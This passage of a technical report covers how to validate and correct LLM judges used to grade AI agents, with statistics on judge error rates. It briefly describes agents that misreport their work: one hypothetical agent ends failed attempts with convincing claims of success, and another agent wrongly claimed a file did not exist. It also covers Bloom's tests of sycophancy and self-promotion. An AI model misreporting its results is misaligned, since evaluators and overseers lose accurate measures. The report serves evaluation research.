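The wording probably contributed. Lù and colleagues asked in their prompt about unnecessary actions that "could lead to unintended side effects", and almost any wasted click could fit that description. A better prompt would list the changes that matter, such as purchases, sent messages, deleted files or edits outside the project, and state whether any of them makes the attempt a failure. A generator given only the task's name will usually describe the goal and leave this out, because the name describes only what the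 agent should do.

Criteria about what an agent must avoid can also be hard to apply when the agent has done something else right. In an example that Peng and colleagues adapted from a real case, a coding assistant had hidden instructions never to reveal secret keys or mention this rule. When a user asked for a key, the assistant refused but explained the rule. The judge had to decide whether the assistant had avoided quoting its hidden instructions, and it answered Yes because the assistant had kept the key secret.

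### Prompt, evidence or ability

A wrong verdict can come from the prompt, the evidence or the judge model, and each cause has a different fix. Several of the studies changed one of these and kept the others mostly the same.

| What changed | Study | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence: 48 screenshots instead of 1 | Wang and colleagues | Accuracy rose by 2 to 7 points |
| Evidence: final page added to the actions and reasoning | Lù and colleagues | F1 rose from 67% to about 71% |
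| Evidence: closing message removed | Advani | AUC changed by −0.02 to +0.08 |
| Prompt: generic checklist added | Advani | AUC changed by −0.06 to +0.04 |
| Prompt: stricter wording, coding trajectories | Peng and colleagues | Score changed by −9 to +12 points |
| Judge model: five models with the same method | Wang and colleagues | Accuracy differed by 6 to 11 points between best and worst |

The strict wording, which required a criterion to be explicitly and completely met, raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B by 11.8 points and that of GPT-OSS-120B by 8.5, but lowered that of Kimi K2.6, a stronger judge, by 9.2. Peng and colleagues conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt, but the result for Kimi doesn't fit that conclusion very well. Each figure comes from only about 170 coding cases, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. Still, the same wording can improve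 a lenient judge's score and lower a strict one's, so a model that writes a judging prompt can't choose the right strictness unless it is told which judge will use the prompt.

The judge model also determines whether errors tend to be missed successes or false passes. With the same five methods, 30 of GPT-5-mini's 48 shared failures were missed successes, while nearly all of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's were false passes. Strong judges also differ in which cases they get wrong. Peng and colleagues compared the errors of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in pairs and found an average overlap of 16% on research reports and 21% on coding trajectories. A second judge from another developer could therefore catch many of the first one's errors, whereas asking the same judge again helps only with verdicts that vary by chance. Peng and colleagues found that most of the gain from repeated voting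 came within the first three to five votes.

RuVerBench comes closest to measuring the judge's ability alone, because it gives the judge a clear, human-written criterion and the work to apply it to. Apart from a few wrong labels, the errors are mostly the judge's own. They amount to 5 to 11 points for the best models, much less than the gap of more than 20 points between generated and human rubrics on RubricBench. The two benchmarks use different tasks and measures, but the comparison suggests that better criteria would improve a strong judge's results more than better application of them would.

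However, writing criteria for each task does not always make judging more accurate. One method that Wang and colleagues tested has a model break the task into necessary sub-goals, then checks the screenshots for each one. With all five judge models, it was 3 to 13 points less accurate than their simple method, which uses the same guidelines for every task. The generated sub-goals may not be the main cause, because the method also looks at only a few neighbouring screenshots at a time.

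To find the cause of an error, a developer can give a person the same prompt and evidence that the judge received. If the person reaches the right verdict, the judge model is the likely problem. If the person can't decide, the developer can add the missing evidence first and then rewrite the criterion, checking after each change whether the verdict becomes clear. Examining twenty or thirty wrong verdicts this way should be enough to show whether a stronger judge, more screenshots or a better prompt would help most.

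## Checks that need few or no human labels

Before a developer can find out why a judge is wrong, a person usually has to identify which verdicts are wrong. Some tests avoid this by using cases where the developer knows in advance what the verdict should be, or how two verdicts should relate, as in the rewording tests described earlier. These tests are inexpensive enough to run on every generated prompt. They don't catch every error, but a prompt that fails one needs attention.

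### Reversing the order of two answers

If a prompt asks for the better of two answers, the developer can run it twice, with the answers in opposite orders, and count the pairs for which the choice changes. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, did this for 650 questions with six answers each. Six answers make 15 pairs, and judging every pair twice takes 19,500 judgments in total. They estimate that these cost less than $7 with a cheap model.

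Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent of the 13 judges, changed its choice between the two answer orders in 7.2% of pairs when the answers came from models of very different ability, and in 25.0% when all six answers came from one model. The figures for people were 14.5% and 33.2%, but these include disagreement between people, because different people saw the two orders.

Repeating the prompt in one order doesn't replace this test, because a judge that favours whichever answer comes first will do so on most repeats. Yagubyan notes that averaging leaves this bias in place.

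The same judgments also allow a check for contradictions. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, at least one of those choices must be wrong. Feng and colleagues count the smallest number of judgments that would have to change to give a consistent ranking, with ties allowed. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the harder set, this was about 4.1 of the 30 judgments per question, so at least about 14% of its judgments were wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because this check misses consistent biases, such as always preferring the longer answer.

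Across the 13 judges, inconsistency had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the error rate on questions with known preferences, so reversal is a good way to compare judge models. Reversal gives weaker evidence about prompts. When judges wrote a rubric for each question and used it for every pair, their inconsistency fell by 16.1%, but on RubricBench, self-written rubrics made almost no difference to accuracy. Generated criteria may therefore make a judge more consistent without making it more accurate.

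A prompt that judges a single trajectory has no pair of attempts whose order can be reversed, and asking the judge to compare two attempts instead would test a different prompt.

### Cases with a known outcome

For agents, a more useful check is to build trajectories whose outcome is certain. In DoorKey, an agent that never moves has failed, and a script that fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the green square has succeeded. A prompt that leads the judge to pass the motionless agent or fail the script isn't ready to use.

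Even programmed checks can pass an agent that does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench and 6% on the retail tasks. In some of these tasks the agent should refuse a request, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the database should end up unchanged. Judging prompts for these tasks have to require that the agent tell the customer it is refusing the request.

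*Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) turns this into a rule for any headline score f:

f(agent that does nothing) + ε ≤ f(reference agent), with ε > 0

The rule rejected two measures of how well an agent had moved code from an Oracle database to PostgreSQL. One compared the behaviour of the old and new code and gave full marks when neither produced any output, so an empty migration scored higher than the real agent's.

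These two extremes catch a judge that passes or fails everything, but they miss subtler faults. *Navital Gym* (2026), a set of simulated office tasks, uses scripted reference agents, which should score 100%, and agents that read nothing, which should solve at most 25% of tasks. On its public set of tax tasks, an agent that read everything but made two mistakes still scored 80%. In *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, Chen (2026) planted defects in benchmark graders and ran a set of checks that included cases with known answers. The checks caught 56 of 63 defective versions, but none detected a grader that was too lenient about numbers.

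Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable VLM Judges*, built a harder test from near misses in MiniGrid, the family of grid worlds that includes DoorKey. For each case, a planner produced a successful run. The researchers then changed one thing in the simulator and replayed the same actions, which now led to failure. A good judge passes only the first run. The researchers showed each judge the frames either combined in one image or as separate images.

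| Judge | Successes passed, combined / separate | Both runs judged correctly, combined / separate | Consistency between layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 6% / 6% | 6% / 6% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% / 67% | 67% / 67% | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 28% / 78% | 22% / 72% | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-32B | 100% / 67% | 0% / 0% | 0.67 |

The percentages suggest only about 18 runs per judge, so small differences mean little. Still, the most consistent judge in the table rejected nearly every success, and Qwen3-32B never judged both runs of a pair correctly.

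A judge may fail this test because it misreads the images, even if the prompt is sound. In a separate comparison on 98 pairs, GPT-5.4 judged both runs correctly in 46.9% of pairs when given images and 76.5% when given a description of the simulator's state. Before rewriting a generated prompt, a developer can try the same cases with a text description of what happened. If the verdicts become correct, the judge probably had trouble interpreting the images.

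The near misses also have to match the task. For humanoid-run, the most useful one would be a recording of a steady walk, which a judge using the generated locomotion prompt would probably pass. To include it, someone has to know that walking isn't enough.

### Damaging good work in controlled steps

Near misses can also be ranked by how wrong they are. In *LLM as a Meta-Judge*, Eigler, Libovický and Hurych (2026) had a language model damage correct answers at six levels, so that nobody had to rate the results. The last two columns below adapt their levels to DoorKey, which they did not test.

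| Level | Damage to a written answer | Possible equivalent in DoorKey | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same meaning in other words | Reaches the goal by another route | Yes |
| 1 | Minor details removed or generalised | Reaches the goal after some wasted steps | Yes |
| 2 | A specific detail missing | Stops one square short of the goal | No |
| 3 | A plausible but wrong name or date | Opens the door and stops | No |
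| 4 | The main subject or object wrong | Picks up the key and stops | No |
| 5 | A fluent but completely wrong answer | Never moves | No |

A judge's scores should fall as the damage increases. For a yes-or-no prompt, the developer also has to decide what level of damage first counts as failure, then check that the verdict changes at that level.

Eigler and colleagues wanted to know whether this test would rank automatic text metrics in the same order as human ratings do. For each metric they calculated two rank correlations, one between its scores and the human ratings and one between its scores and the damage levels. They then correlated the two lists:

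meta-correlation = ρ(correlations with people, correlations with damage)

The values ranged from 0.78 to 0.96 for questions in Czech, across three models used to damage the texts, with and without examples in the prompt. They were much less dependable for news summaries (0.04 to 0.83) and for translation from English to Czech (0.28 to 0.49). The metrics mostly compared a text with a reference answer, and none was a judging prompt for an agent. The result is therefore encouraging for tasks with short factual answers, but it provides little evidence about long trajectories.

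The model that introduces the damage can also make the same mistakes as the judge. Eigler and colleagues consider this a critical problem when the same model does both jobs. If a generator wrongly treats opening the door as completing DoorKey, its level 0 example may end at the door.

In an environment that can replay actions, a program can do the damage instead. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, did this with a simulated customer-service desk. A script handles each request correctly, and a program then introduces one fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Mohammadi compares each faulty run with the clean run it came from:

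Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean versions flagged

| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-billion-parameter model, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| Same model, told to check every step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, told to check every step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |

The smallest model flagged 397 of 400 runs, so without the clean runs it would look like the best judge. Each faulty run also has to be compared with its matching clean run, because the judge in the first row flagged some kinds of request more often than others, whether or not the agent had made a mistake. When a fault left the reply unchanged, this judge received the same text for both versions, so its Δ was zero, yet it still flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs for each such kind of fault.

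Planted faults can be easier to find than real ones. In a later run, the larger model flagged 44 of 50 planted cases of an agent stopping too early, but only 6 of 13 cases in which a real agent did so. Detection can also depend on a few words in the planted fault. The program added four different false promises to replies. The judge caught one of them in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases combined.

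To test a judge that uses a rubric, a developer can remove the evidence for one criterion and see whether the verdict on that criterion changes. *AgentVidBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about videos, did this with the milestones that an agent should reach. The judge lowered its rating of the affected milestone in 73% of cases. In the rest, it still counted the milestone as covered after all the evidence for it was removed.

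### Reversing the response or the criterion

A judge should change its verdict when a response that meets a criterion is replaced with one that violates it, or when the response stays the same and the criterion is reversed. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on health conversations from HealthBench, with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge.

For the first test, another model wrote one response to meet a criterion and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the results were:

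| Verdict on the two responses | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Passed only the one that met the criterion | 186 (37.7%) |
| Passed only the one that violated it | 88 (17.8%) |
| Passed both | 107 (21.7%) |
| Failed both | 112 (22.7%) |

Random guessing would produce the first result 25% of the time. Counting each verdict separately, the judge was correct about 60% of the time, assuming the responses were as intended. Bagaria and colleagues inspected the pairs but acknowledge that some errors may remain.

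The second test reversed the criterion and kept each response the same. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for Gemma's responses and 32.2% for Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge answered that the response met neither the original criterion nor the reversed one.

Some of those verdicts may have been correct, because an answer can fail both a criterion and its opposite. For example, an answer that never mentions antibiotics meets neither "recommends antibiotics" nor "advises against antibiotics". A developer should therefore negate the criterion instead, for example by changing "the agent reaches the green square" to "the agent does not reach the green square". Exactly one of these is true of any complete trajectory, so if the judge answers Yes to both or No to both, one verdict is wrong.

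Bagaria and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict the judge's verdicts from the text of HealthBench criteria alone, without the conversations or responses. On criteria held back from training, balanced accuracy was between 0.80 and 0.88, depending on which model had written the responses. Words such as "fail" and "not" were more common in criteria that the judge marked as unmet.

This doesn't prove that the judge ignored the responses. Some criteria are harder to meet, and a classifier can learn that a small model rarely gives an exact drug dose. The reversal tests are better evidence of a problem because they keep the rest of the case fixed. But they used one small, old judge, so a current model may do much better.

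Reversing the criterion exposes a judge that reacts to the tone of a prompt or favours one answer. A criterion that is clear but wrong can still pass this check, because the judge can follow both it and its negation perfectly.

### Bloom: testing a generated evaluation

Anthropic's Bloom shows how several of these ideas work together. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, describe a tool that turns a description of a behaviour into a complete evaluation. One of their examples is "delusional sycophancy", in which a model encourages a user's delusions. Bloom works in four stages:

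1. **Understanding.** A model reads the description and any example transcripts, and writes a fuller account of what to measure and why.
2. **Ideation.** A model invents scenarios that might bring out the behaviour, such as a user who believes they can communicate telepathically with a pet.
3. **Rollout.** A model plays the user and simulates any tools while the model under test responds.
4. **Judgment.** A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the presence of the behaviour. A further model summarises the whole set.

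The main result is the share of transcripts that score at least 7. There is no correct value to check this share against, because nobody knows how often a model actually encourages delusions.

Gupta and colleagues therefore made models with known tendencies by instructing Claude models to show ten unusual behaviours, such as defending inanimate objects as if they had moral worth. They hid these instructions from the judge. For each behaviour, they generated 50 conversations with the altered model and 50 with the ordinary one, and repeated this three times.

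Bloom separated the two models for nine of the ten behaviours. Anthropic's chart shows the rate for defending objects rising from almost zero to about 70%. The exception was self-promotion, where the ordinary model scored about as high as the altered one. The judge was not at fault, because the ordinary model really did promote itself that often, but the researchers had to read the transcripts to establish this.

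This checks the whole process, from scenarios to scores, against a known outcome, and it would catch a generator whose scenarios never bring out the behaviour. However, it would miss a description that left out part of the behaviour, because Gupta and colleagues gave the same description to the altered models and to Bloom. It also checks only that one rate is higher than the other, so a judge that reported 70% when the true rate was 40% would still separate the models.

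In a separate test, the researchers scored 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 judge models. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, compared with 0.75 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.23 for GPT-OSS-120B. The Claude models had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judging prompts by studying those models' mistakes.

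With 40 transcripts, the uncertainty range around 0.86 is roughly 0.75 to 0.92. Each behaviour had only three or four transcripts, too few to show whether the judge works for that behaviour. A new description would produce an evaluation that neither test had covered.

Gupta and colleagues also warn that Bloom is less suitable for checking whether an agent actually completed a task. Bloom's validation is a useful example for developers of judges that check task completion, but the results don't apply to those judges.

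### Consistent and wrong

Several judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model judges rated how comprehensive legal analyses were and agreed with each other much more than three people did (0.41 compared with 0.09 on Krippendorff-style α, where 1 is perfect agreement). Yet each judge's correlation with the human consensus was only 0.16 to 0.33. *GroundEval* (2026) gives an example of how this can happen. An agent claimed that a document didn't exist without opening the file that would have disproved the claim, and two judges that saw only its answer scored it 0.90 and 0.85.

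Consistency can't show whether a judging prompt is trustworthy. For example, suppose a DoorKey judge answers Yes whenever the agent opens the door, and the agent makes 100 attempts.

| What the agent does | Attempts | Judge's verdict | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never opens the door | 60 | No | No |
| Opens the door but doesn't reach the goal | 25 | Yes | No |
| Opens the door and reaches the goal | 15 | Yes | Yes |

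The judge reports a success rate of 40% when the true rate is 15%. It gives the same verdicts when asked again or in different words, and the opposite verdicts when the question is negated. When it compares two attempts, it always picks the one with the open door, regardless of their order. It fails the agent that never moves and passes the scripted solution.

In Unlock, where the agent only has to open the door, all of these verdicts would be correct. The judge behaves identically in both tasks, so a developer cannot use consistency tests to find out which task it is measuring. One scripted run that opens the door and stops would be enough to expose the error in DoorKey, but someone who knows what the task requires must label that run a failure.

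## Measuring the judge's errors and correcting the success rate

With enough such labels, a developer can measure how often the judge passes a failure or fails a success, and use these error rates to correct the success rate. The arithmetic is short, but it is hard to get error rates that are precise enough and that apply to the agent in question.

### From the judged rate to the true rate

Let θ be the true success rate, q1 the judge's sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a share q1 of the successes, which make up θ of all attempts. It also wrongly passes a share 1 − q0 of the failures, which make up the other 1 − θ. The judged success rate p is therefore:

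p = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Rogan and Gladen proposed this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to judge models.

The DoorKey judge that Sharony and colleagues used had a sensitivity of 0.993 and a specificity of 0.883. It passed 29.8% of the 2,000 clips, so the corrected rate is (0.298 + 0.883 − 1) / (0.883 + 0.993 − 1), or about 21%. The corrected rate matches the true rate because the error rates were measured on the same clips. The formula is useful for clips that nobody has labelled.

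If the error rates stayed the same, the judge would report these success rates for other agents:

| True success rate | Judged success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 12% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 21% | 30% |
| 50% | 55% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 100% | 99% |

The judge's errors distort the success rate most when successes are rare. If further training doubled an agent's true success rate from 2% to 4%, the judged rate would rise only from 13% to 15%. Above a true rate of about 94%, missed successes outnumber failures judged as successes, so the judged rate is slightly too low.

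The denominator of the correction formula, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J. If the judge's error rates are the same for two agents, the measured difference between their success rates is the true difference multiplied by J. Here J is 0.88, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.8. A judge that guesses at random has a J of 0, so the formula can't recover the true success rate from its verdicts.

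### The same verdicts against a looser definition

Sharony and colleagues also compared the verdicts with a looser label, under which a clip was positive if the agent picked up the key, opened the door or reached the goal. The true rate for this label is calculated from their published precision and recall.

| What counts as success | True rate | Judged rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Precision |
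|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | 21% | 30% | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Reaching any of the three milestones | 44% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.92 |

The verdicts are identical in both rows, but the judged success rate is 9 points too high under one definition and 14 points too low under the other. The formula can correct either bias once someone has chosen a definition and labelled clips by it.

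### How many labels the correction needs

A developer usually has to estimate the judge's error rates from a small validation set. Suppose people label 50 attempts and find 10 successes and 40 failures. The judge passes 9 of the successes, which suggests a sensitivity of 90%, but the true figure could be from about 60% to 98%. It rejects 35 of the failures, which puts its specificity between about 74% and 95%.

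This uncertainty carries over to the corrected success rate. Lee and colleagues use the following standard error, where n is the number of attempts the judge has assessed, m1 the number of labelled successes and m0 the number of labelled failures:

standard error = √[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1 ] / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Running the judge on more attempts reduces only the first term. If the judge in this example passes 30% of 2,000 unlabelled attempts, the corrected rate is 23%, with a 95% interval from 11% to 34%. Nearly all of that width comes from having only 50 labels. Lee and colleagues also adjust the interval for small samples, partly by adding one right and one wrong verdict to each class. The adjusted interval runs from 9% to 37%.

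In their simulations, which used 200 labels and 1,000 judged cases, these intervals contained the true rate close to 95% of the time. Intervals calculated from the raw verdicts almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the two kinds of error canceled out.

Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. This example is a poor guide to planning because its corrected rate is exactly zero and the interval can't extend below zero. For the same judge, with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, an interval that narrow around a true rate of one third requires nearly 900 labels by their formula.

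Dividing the labels unevenly can help. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with about 10 labelled successes and 10 labelled failures, then choosing the rest so that:

m0 / m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0) / (1 − q1)]

For the DoorKey judge, this gives about nine labelled failures for every labelled success, because false successes cause most of the uncertainty. But nobody knows whether an attempt succeeded until someone has labelled it, so a developer may have to label many extra attempts to get the right mix, and each extra label takes as much work as the others.

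### Whether the judge saves any labelling

If the 50 labelled attempts are a random sample, the developer can also estimate the success rate from those labels alone. Ten successes in 50 attempts is a success rate of 20%, with an interval from 9% to 31%. This interval is slightly narrower than the one from the correction formula, so the 2,000 model verdicts did not make the estimate more precise.

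Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction does better than using the same labels to estimate the success rate directly. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal and it has judged many attempts, this depends on the true success rate.

| Sensitivity and specificity | True success rates at which the judge helps |
|---|---|
| 85% or lower | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |

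Seven judges were tested on pairs of chatbot answers from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better answer, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

Multiple-choice exams allow a larger test, because the answer key shows exactly how often a judge is wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) had eight models judge each other's answers, which gives 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Using the judge would have reduced the number of human labels needed for only 6 pairs on the text exam MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. These results assume an ideal split between labelled successes and failures and ignore the work of finding that split, so real savings would be smaller.

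An accurate judge did not always reduce the number of labels needed. Claude Sonnet 5 was 84% accurate as a judge of GPT-5.5, but correcting its verdicts would have taken four times as many labels as checking GPT-5.5 directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been almost as accurate. When GPT-5.5 judged Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, it was 89% accurate, and correcting its verdicts would have taken about 30% fewer labels than direct checking.

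### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula takes only the two error rates from the labelled attempts. It doesn't use the share of them that succeeded, although in a random sample this share is itself an estimate of the success rate. Prediction-powered inference starts from this share and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = human rate on labelled attempts + λ × (judged rate on all attempts − judged rate on labelled attempts)

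The adjustment corrects for a labelled sample that happens to contain too many or too few successes. If the judge passes a smaller share of the labelled attempts than of the others, the sample probably contains too few successes, so the estimate goes up. The method multiplies the difference between the two pass rates by a weight λ and adds the result to the estimate, so the judge has no influence when λ is 0. A refinement called PPI++ chooses the λ that gives the estimate the smallest variance.

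In the example above, the judge passed 14 of the 50 labelled attempts (28%) and 30% of the rest. The table compares the methods, all with simple large-sample intervals.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 20% | 9% to 31% |
| Correction formula | 23% | 11% to 34% |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 22% | 12% to 32% |
| Prediction-powered, best λ (0.6) | 21% | 13% to 29% |

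With the best weight, the 50 labels are about as informative as 93 would be without a judge. The advantage is larger with a better judge. If the DoorKey judge assessed very many clips and people labelled a random sample of them, estimating the 21% success rate to within 5 points would take about 250 labels without the judge, 170 with the correction formula and 100 with prediction-powered inference.

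*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) describes evalstats, a Python package based on this method, and gives rules of thumb for the method derived from simulations. The squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels should be at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the judge is too poor to use. The squared correlation is 0.48 for the judge in the example and 0.60 for the DoorKey judge. The package does not report any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. That is the minimum for the method to work at all, and the interval from 15 labels would usually be too wide to compare two agents.

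Arawjo also warns against running significance tests on raw verdicts, even when the judge agrees closely with people. Suppose two agents each succeed half the time, but the judge slightly prefers the style of one and reports success rates of 50% and 52%. With 10,000 attempts each, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.005. More attempts would make this false result look more certain, because they reduce random error but not the judge's bias. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge with "substantial agreement" produced a false finding that looked highly significant, even though the procedure included several judges, a held-out validation set and two human raters.

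### Testing an agent against a limit

Sometimes a developer only needs to show that an agent fails less often than some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, convert the limit on true failures into a limit on judged failures:

judged limit = f + (t − f) × true limit

Here t is the share of failures that the judge marks as failures, and f is the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures. If t is 90%, f is 10% and the agent may fail at most 25% of the time, the limit on the judged failure rate is 30%.

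The test then subtracts a margin for uncertainty, so that an agent over the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. With 10,000 judged attempts and 100 labels, 25 of them failures, the margin is 5 points, so the judged failure rate has to be below 25%. An agent would need a true failure rate of about 19% to have a 50% chance of passing. If the test used the 100 labels without the judge, the agent would need a rate of about 18%, so the judge helps very little.

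If the developer knew the judge's error rates exactly, an agent with a true failure rate of 24% would have an even chance, so most of the margin comes from having to estimate those rates. Feng and colleagues also found this effect in their experiments. Their method certified good models less often than versions of prediction-powered inference did, but it shows directly how accurate a judge must be to be worth using.

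### Error rates that change with the agent

The correction assumes that the judge's error rates fit the agent being measured. The DoorKey results show that this assumption can easily fail. The judge passed 137 of roughly 470 clips (29%) in which the agent reached a milestone but not the goal, and 48 of about 1,118 clips (4%) in which it reached no milestone. The overall false-success rate of 12% is an average over these two kinds of failure, and their mix depends on how well the agent plays.

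If one agent wandered at random and another always picked up the key, but neither ever reached the goal, the judge would report success rates of about 4% and 29%. Correcting these with the average error rates would give −8% and 20%. The negative figure shows that the error rates don't fit the first agent, but the 20% looks plausible even though the second agent's true rate is also zero.

A correction can also make the wrong agent look better. In this hypothetical example, the judge has 90% sensitivity for both agents but lower specificity for agent B, perhaps because B ends its failed attempts with more convincing claims of success.

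| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 40% | 30% |
| Specificity | 90% | 70% |
| Judged success rate | 42% | 48% |
| Corrected with A's error rates | 40% | 48% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 40% | 30% |

Using A's error rates for both agents widens B's false lead from 6 points to nearly 8, because the formula divides every difference by J, including differences caused by the judge's errors. A lower J inflates these differences more.

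*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem with real models. Two judges graded the answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to MMLU-Pro questions in mathematics and biology.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
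| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In mathematics, the differences in J between the two models were small enough to be due to chance, and the corrections worked fairly well. In biology, the differences were too large to be due to chance, and correcting both models with shared error rates gave, with high confidence, a negative estimate for a difference that was actually positive.

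Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison. Models should share error rates only if the interval for their difference in J includes zero, but even that isn't sufficient, because a small validation set will often fail to detect a real difference. This check needs labels for every model, which removes much of the saving from reusing labels.

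Prediction-powered inference has a different weakness. It needs the labelled attempts to be representative of the attempts being measured, including their success rate. Suppose people labelled clips from a DoorKey agent that succeeds half the time, and the developer then used those labels for a new agent with a true success rate of 2%. With λ = 1, the method would subtract the judge's 5-point bias on the old agent from the new agent's judged rate of 13% and give 8%. The correction formula would correctly give 2% if the judge's error rates were the same for both agents. Lee and colleagues recommend the formula for this reason. Fiedler's results show that error rates often differ between models, so it is safest to label some fresh attempts from each agent.

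New tasks raise the same problem, especially when each has its own generated prompt. A prompt that leaves out the decisive criterion will make the judge pass almost every near miss, while the prompt for the next task may work well. A labeled random sample of attempts from the whole benchmark can correct the overall success rate, but not the rate for any single task. Labeling one attempt at each of 100 tasks also provides much more information than labeling ten attempts at each of 10, because a faulty prompt tends to cause the same error every time.

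Any change to the judge model, the prompt or the threshold also changes the error rates. The human labels remain valid because they describe the attempts, not the judge, so the developer can recalculate the error rates by running the new judge on the same labelled attempts.

### Designing the validation study

Three agent benchmarks validated their judges in different ways. *LongDS-Bench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) hid the judge's verdicts from the annotators. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) had annotators review the judge's scores and reasons. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) had people label attempts by only one of the models it later compared.

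#### Hiding the verdict

Four annotators for OpenSkillEval, a benchmark of tasks such as making slides and reports, rated the judge's work from 1 to 3. A 3 meant that both the score and the reasons were sound, and a 1 meant the score was unreasonable. The average rating was 2.86, and about 6% of ratings were 1. All four gave the same rating in 75.0% of cases.

This shows that people found most of the scores defensible, but not how often they would have given a different score themselves. A persuasive explanation can lead readers to accept a verdict they would not have reached alone. Sensitivity and specificity also can't be calculated without independent labels. Ying and colleagues found that a second model's scores correlated closely with the judge's (rank correlation of 0.82), but both models could share the same mistakes.

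A side study for LongDS-Bench suggests that people agree with a model more often when they can see its answer. A model sorted agents' errors into categories, and people checked its choices. They agreed with the model in 81.5% of cases when they picked a category without seeing its choice, and in 89.0% when they saw its choice and the supporting evidence. The two conditions used different groups of 200 cases, which could explain part of the gap. But the second group deliberately included cases that were hard to classify, which should have lowered agreement.

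#### Choosing the cases

The main validation study for LongDS-Bench covered 450 answers to data-analysis questions, 90 from each of five models. The annotators saw the question, the reference answer and the model's answer, and followed the same instructions as the judge.

| | Human: correct | Human: wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 207 | 22 | 229 |
| Judge: wrong | 9 | 212 | 221 |

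They agreed with the judge on 93.1% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.86. Xu and colleagues chose the sample so that the judge had passed about half of it. This is an efficient way to find both kinds of error, but the judge passed only about 41% of answers on the whole benchmark, so the table doesn't give its sensitivity and specificity there.

The table does show how often each verdict was right. People accepted 90.4% of the answers that the judge had passed and 4.1% of those it had failed. The estimated true rate is therefore 0.41 × 90.4% + 0.59 × 4.1%, or about 39%, only slightly below the judge's 41%. A developer who put sensitivity and specificity straight from the table into the correction formula would get 37%.

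Developers can use the judge's verdicts to choose which cases to label if they reweight the results in this way. This method works best when the labelled cases come from the agent being measured. Precision depends on an agent's success rate, so these averages over five models could be wrong for any one of them.

Choi and colleagues show how much the choice of cases to check can affect the precision of an estimate. They grouped GPT-5.5's exam answers by the model's confidence and simulated checking 200 of them. Taking equal numbers from every group used too many labels on small groups, and the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points, compared with 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size.

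#### Covering every agent

iOSWorld has 133 tasks on a simulated iPhone. Jang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.4 Mini, with human labels on 128 trajectories, all from Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy was 89% and kappa was 0.77. They then used the judge to compare six models, each with and without access to a text description of the screen.

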